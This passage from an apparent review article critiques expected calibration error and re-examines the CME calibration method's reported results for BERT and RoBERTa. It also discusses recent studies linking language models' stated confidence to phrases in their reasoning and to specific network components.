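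ECE also depends on accuracy. If a model always reports confidence $q$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time, its ECE is $|a - q|$, so an overconfident model can improve its ECE just by making fewer mistakes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, compared pairs of language models and found a correlation of $-0.67$ between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE. When they restricted the comparison to questions that both models got right or both got wrong, the ranking often flipped. This matters little for most of CME's results because accuracy barely moved, but RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose by 0.66 percentage points. If the classifier is overconfident throughout, that alone would lower ECE by 0.66 points, about a third of the reported fall from 3.62 to 1.57.

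### Bins and chance

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. Suppose a classifier makes 50 predictions with confidence 0.91, all correct, and 50 with confidence 0.99, of which 45 are correct. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 fall between 0.9 and 1.0. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.95 gives a gap of 0.09 between confidence and accuracy in each half, so the ECE becomes 0.09. The classifier is also right more often when it is less confident, which can't be seen in the single bin.

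*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) ranked eight recalibration techniques on one image dataset by 32 versions of calibration error. The rankings differed greatly, even though the predictions were the same. *JUCAL* (2026) reports that calibrate-then-pool came second overall on the paper's other measures but was among the worst on ECE. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) suggests instead measuring how much recalibration, fitted on separate data, would reduce the loss under a proper score. ECE remains in wide use, as Pavlovic (2025) notes in *Understanding Model Calibration*, perhaps because it is easy to grasp.

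Chance sets a floor under ECE as well. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will show small gaps in a finite test set, and because ECE takes absolute values, the gaps add up. With $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions in bin $b$ and average confidence $p_b$, the expected total is roughly

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2\,p_b(1-p_b)}{\pi\, n_b}}.$$

The SNLI test set has 4,921 examples. If three quarters of the predictions have an average confidence of 0.98 and the rest are spread evenly over the five bins below 0.9, a perfectly calibrated classifier would still show a calibration error of about 0.7% on average. The exact figure depends on that assumed spread, but the best SNLI results in this literature, between 0.6% and 0.8%, are already about that low. Averaging over random seeds doesn't remove this limit.

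### CME against simpler remedies

The table shows the ECE that Li and colleagues report after temperature scaling, in per cent, with the standard deviation across five seeds. "Mixup" is Park and Caragea's method.

| Test data | BERT | BERT, mixup | BERT, CME | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, mixup | RoBERTa, CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.14 ± 1.0 | 0.77 ± 0.7 | 0.64 ± 0.2 | 0.84 ± 0.8 | 0.63 ± 0.5 | 0.61 ± 0.2 |
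| QQP | 0.97 ± 0.1 | 1.02 ± 0.6 | 0.70 ± 0.1 | 0.88 ± 0.6 | 1.41 ± 0.2 | 1.16 ± 0.1 |
| SWAG | 0.85 ± 0.4 | 0.81 ± 0.2 | 0.69 ± 0.2 | 0.76 ± 0.7 | 1.03 ± 0.2 | 0.69 ± 0.2 |
| MNLI | 3.61 ± 1.7 | 3.50 ± 0.6 | 1.59 ± 0.6 | 1.46 ± 2.5 | 1.18 ± 1.4 | 1.01 ± 0.3 |
| TPPDB | 7.15 ± 0.9 | 3.16 ± 1.2 | 1.59 ± 0.2 | 7.86 ± 0.5 | 1.89 ± 1.2 | 1.71 ± 0.8 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.83 ± 2.1 | 4.11 ± 1.5 | 2.11 ± 0.4 | 11.22 ± 2.9 | 2.08 ± 1.5 | 1.44 ± 0.6 |

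On the three in-domain sets, BERT with CME clearly beats ordinary BERT only on QQP, and RoBERTa with CME doesn't clearly beat ordinary RoBERTa on any of them. On QQP, ordinary RoBERTa leads by 0.28 points, about one standard error. But CME's results vary less from seed to seed, which is a modest practical advantage.

With BERT and no temperature scaling, Park and Caragea's method has a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than CME on both TPPDB and HellaSWAG. On TPPDB, its ECE is 5.69 ± 0.7, compared with 7.77 ± 0.8 for CME. The gaps on both datasets exceed four standard errors.

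Label smoothing, which is simpler than either, also beats unscaled CME on HellaSWAG. It trains the classifier towards, say, 0.9 for the true class instead of 1, and splits the remaining 0.1 among the other classes. Desai and Durrett's smoothed BERT had an ECE of 5.73% and their smoothed RoBERTa 2.14%, compared with 9.01% for RoBERTa with CME. But smoothing lowers confidence everywhere, including where it was about right. On SNLI, it raised BERT's ECE from 2.54% to 7.12%.

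Li and colleagues did not retrain the ordinary models, which also weakens all these comparisons. Desai and Durrett give BERT's unscaled ECE on MNLI as 7.03%. Park and Caragea, who say they took the figures from that paper, give 7.09%, and so do Li and colleagues. Both later teams therefore compared their own training runs with someone else's, and some settings differed. For example, Park and Caragea trained BERT in batches of 16, while Li and colleagues used batches of 32 for two of the three tasks. Such differences may explain some of the smaller gaps.

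### Which data set the temperature

The most impressive result in the table is on HellaSWAG, where BERT with CME has an ECE of 2.11% after temperature scaling and ordinary BERT has 12.83%. Before scaling, the two were only about a point apart, at 11.64% and 12.62%. Almost the whole gain appears when the temperature is applied, so it matters how each temperature was chosen.

Temperature scaling did not improve ordinary BERT's calibration on HellaSWAG, where ECE rose slightly from 12.62% to 12.83%. Desai and Durrett state that they learned the temperature on in-domain development data, here SWAG, and then used it on both SWAG and HellaSWAG. They list BERT's best temperature as 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG. Dividing logits by 0.99 makes a classifier very slightly more confident, which fits the small rise in ECE. A temperature of 3.61 would have changed the result far more.

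Li and colleagues say only that they searched for temperatures "using development sets", with stored logits "of each dataset". They don't say which development set they used for HellaSWAG, but their numbers allow a rough check. Suppose that one of the four options leads and the other three share the remaining probability equally. A temperature $T$ then changes a confidence of $c$ to

$$c_T = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + 3\left(\frac{1-c}{3}\right)^{1/T}}.$$

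BERT with CME answers 34.75% of HellaSWAG questions correctly. If it is overconfident in every bin, an ECE of 11.64% means its average confidence is about 46.4%. ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so an ECE of 2.11% requires an average confidence of at most 36.9%. Lowering average confidence from 46.4% to 36.9% requires a temperature of about 1.7.

On SWAG, the same model was already well calibrated, with an accuracy of 79% and an ECE of 1.16%. A temperature of 1.7 would lower a confidence of 79% to about 58% and raise the ECE to around 20%, but Li and colleagues report 0.69%. These estimates would change somewhat because confidence varies between questions, but no single temperature could plausibly produce both the SWAG and HellaSWAG results. Li and colleagues therefore almost certainly fitted a separate temperature on HellaSWAG's development data and compared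 the result with a baseline whose temperature came from SWAG.

If so, the comparison is unequal, and the large gain is weak evidence for CME. In the same rough calculation, Desai and Durrett's temperature of 3.61 would lower ordinary BERT's average confidence from about 47% to 30%, much closer to its accuracy of 34.5%. They don't report the resulting ECE, but anyone could compute it by rerunning their public code. The TPPDB comparison probably has the same problem, since BERT's best temperature there was 2.91, compared with 1.34 on QQP. Park and Caragea also refer only to "development datasets", so it is unclear which data they used to set the temperature for their scaled results.

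Fitting a temperature on the new kind of data is legitimate, but it requires labelled examples from that source, of which HellaSWAG's development set has 5,021, and the experiment then no longer tests how well confidence carries over to an unfamiliar source. A low ECE is also easy to get on HellaSWAG. BERT answers about 35% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing, so reporting a confidence of 0.35 for every question would give a very low ECE.

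CME's best out-of-domain evidence comes from MNLI. BERT's best temperatures for SNLI and MNLI are close, at 1.20 and 1.41, so the choice of development data matters less. Even without temperature scaling, CME cut BERT's ECE on MNLI by more than 60%. Park and Caragea's method did almost as well, with an ECE of 2.73% against CME's 2.65%. The gain is therefore probably real, but it doesn't seem to require word-importance scores.

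### What later work has tested

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of CME's calibration results, or a version for current language models. Ye and Durrett's calibrator has had more follow-up, but it is still weak when moved to a different kind of question. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023), which compares calibration methods for text classifiers, mentions an earlier finding that classifiers that lean on keywords can be overconfident on unfamiliar texts containing those keywords. CME's rule could make this overconfidence worse, because it ties high confidence to telling words.

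Tropeano and colleagues also measured ECE after removing attention layers from their language models. Like the faithfulness scores, ECE could change sharply while accuracy stayed the same. They didn't use the attributions to adjust confidence. Some of the change in ECE may be chance, since their smallest dataset has only 277 examples. At that size, a perfectly calibrated two-class model with predictions spread evenly over five bins would still have an expected ECE of about 4%.

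The closest recent counterpart to word-guided confidence is *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis* (Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026), which examines the words that models write themselves. The study covered nine language models that reason in writing before answering multiple-choice questions, and used a regression to predict a model's confidence in its answer from the phrases in its reasoning. For a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, phrases such as "looking options" went with high confidence and phrases such as "double check" with low confidence. Many of the phrases that most strongly predicted confidence had no weight in a second regression that predicted whether the answer was right.

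To test whether the phrases cause the confidence or are only correlated with it, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence. As a check, they told the models to use those phrases in a separate run. The table shows results for three of the nine models. The Brier score here is summed over all the answer options, so it can exceed 1.

| Model | Instruction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
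|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Llama | None | 0.620 | 0.245 | 0.615 |
| R1 Llama | Avoid the phrases | 0.251 | 0.079 | 0.769 |
| R1 Llama | Use the phrases | 0.488 | 0.267 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3 | None | 0.759 | 0.198 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3 | Avoid the phrases | 0.826 | 0.166 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3 | Use the phrases | 0.815 | 0.167 | 0.359 |
| Qwen 2.5 | None | 0.274 | 0.329 | 0.944 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Avoid the phrases | 0.501 | 0.205 | 0.657 |
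| Qwen 2.5 | Use the phrases | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.849 |

Avoiding the phrases lowered ECE for seven of the nine models, and Ozaki and colleagues conclude that it calibrates models without harming performance. That is wrong for R1 Llama, whose ECE fell by two thirds because it started guessing with suitably low confidence, while its Brier score got worse. Across the nine models, the Brier score improved for five and worsened for four.

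Telling models to use the phrases also lowered ECE for five models, which is hard to explain if the phrases inflate confidence. For Qwen3, the two instructions had almost the same effect, so any extra instruction might have worked as well. Qwen 2.5 provides the strongest evidence that the phrases matter, since avoiding them helped much more than using them. A control with randomly chosen phrases would show how much of that result depends on these five phrases.

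### Tracing stated confidence to parts of the network

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) apply attribution to a model's components instead of the words in its input. They also explain a different output, the confidence that the model states as a number from 0 to 99 after answering a factual question. Their models are Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B.

1. They take a question that the model answered wrongly with high confidence, and make a copy of the conversation in which the correct answer replaces the model's own.
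2. They measure the model's leaning towards high confidence as the average logit of high numbers, such as 85 and 90, minus the average logit of low ones, such as 10 and 20.
3. Using cases in which this leaning drops sharply in the altered copy, they apply a variant of integrated gradients to score how much each connection in the network contributes to the difference.
4. They add up the scores for each component, which is either an attention head or a feed-forward layer (a part that processes each position in the text separately).
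5. They change the highest-scoring components and check whether the leaning changes.

Most work on word scores lacks the last step, which proved necessary here. For Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity, the first feed-forward layer had the second-highest score, but altering that layer alone, at the position just before the model writes its confidence, had no effect. Other components passed the test, mostly in the middle and later layers, and these were largely the same on all three question sets. Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the leaning on the two sets where Zhao and colleagues report this test.

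They then tried two ways to correct the stated confidence on complete datasets, including questions the models had answered correctly. One replaces the output of the top ten components with a fixed average. The other, steering, subtracts part of the direction associated with overconfidence. On PopQA, steering cut Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, and the fixed average cut Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018.

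However, the method with the lowest ECE did not have the best Brier score. Llama's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.161 with the fixed average and 0.146 with moderate steering, although steering had the higher ECE, 0.063. A fixed average probably removes some of the differences between questions. Qwen was right 62.5% of the time on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Reporting a confidence of 0.625 for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.234, better than the 0.263 from the best steering.

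Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve from stated confidence to the probability of being right, had a lower ECE than either intervention in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, reaching 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. They say they aimed to find the mechanism, not to outperform such methods, and the interventions support their account of where the inflated confidence comes from.

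The mechanism has little to do with whether the answer is right. When Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's wrong answers with correct ones, the leaning towards high confidence fell by 8.5 on average. It fell by 7.7 with a plausible wrong answer and by 8.7 with an unrelated phrase, such as "board game" for a man's occupation. The components seem to raise confidence in whatever answer the model has given, so knowing they were active wouldn't identify the mistakes.

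Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, likewise trace overconfidence to a model's failure to take its answer into account. Integrated gradients had pointed to the same fault, with the words of the answer counting for less than those of the question or the instructions. They fine-tune the model so that its stated confidence depends on the answer it gave. Word scores thus helped diagnose a general defect in how a model reports confidence, and further training corrected it without adjusting individual scores.
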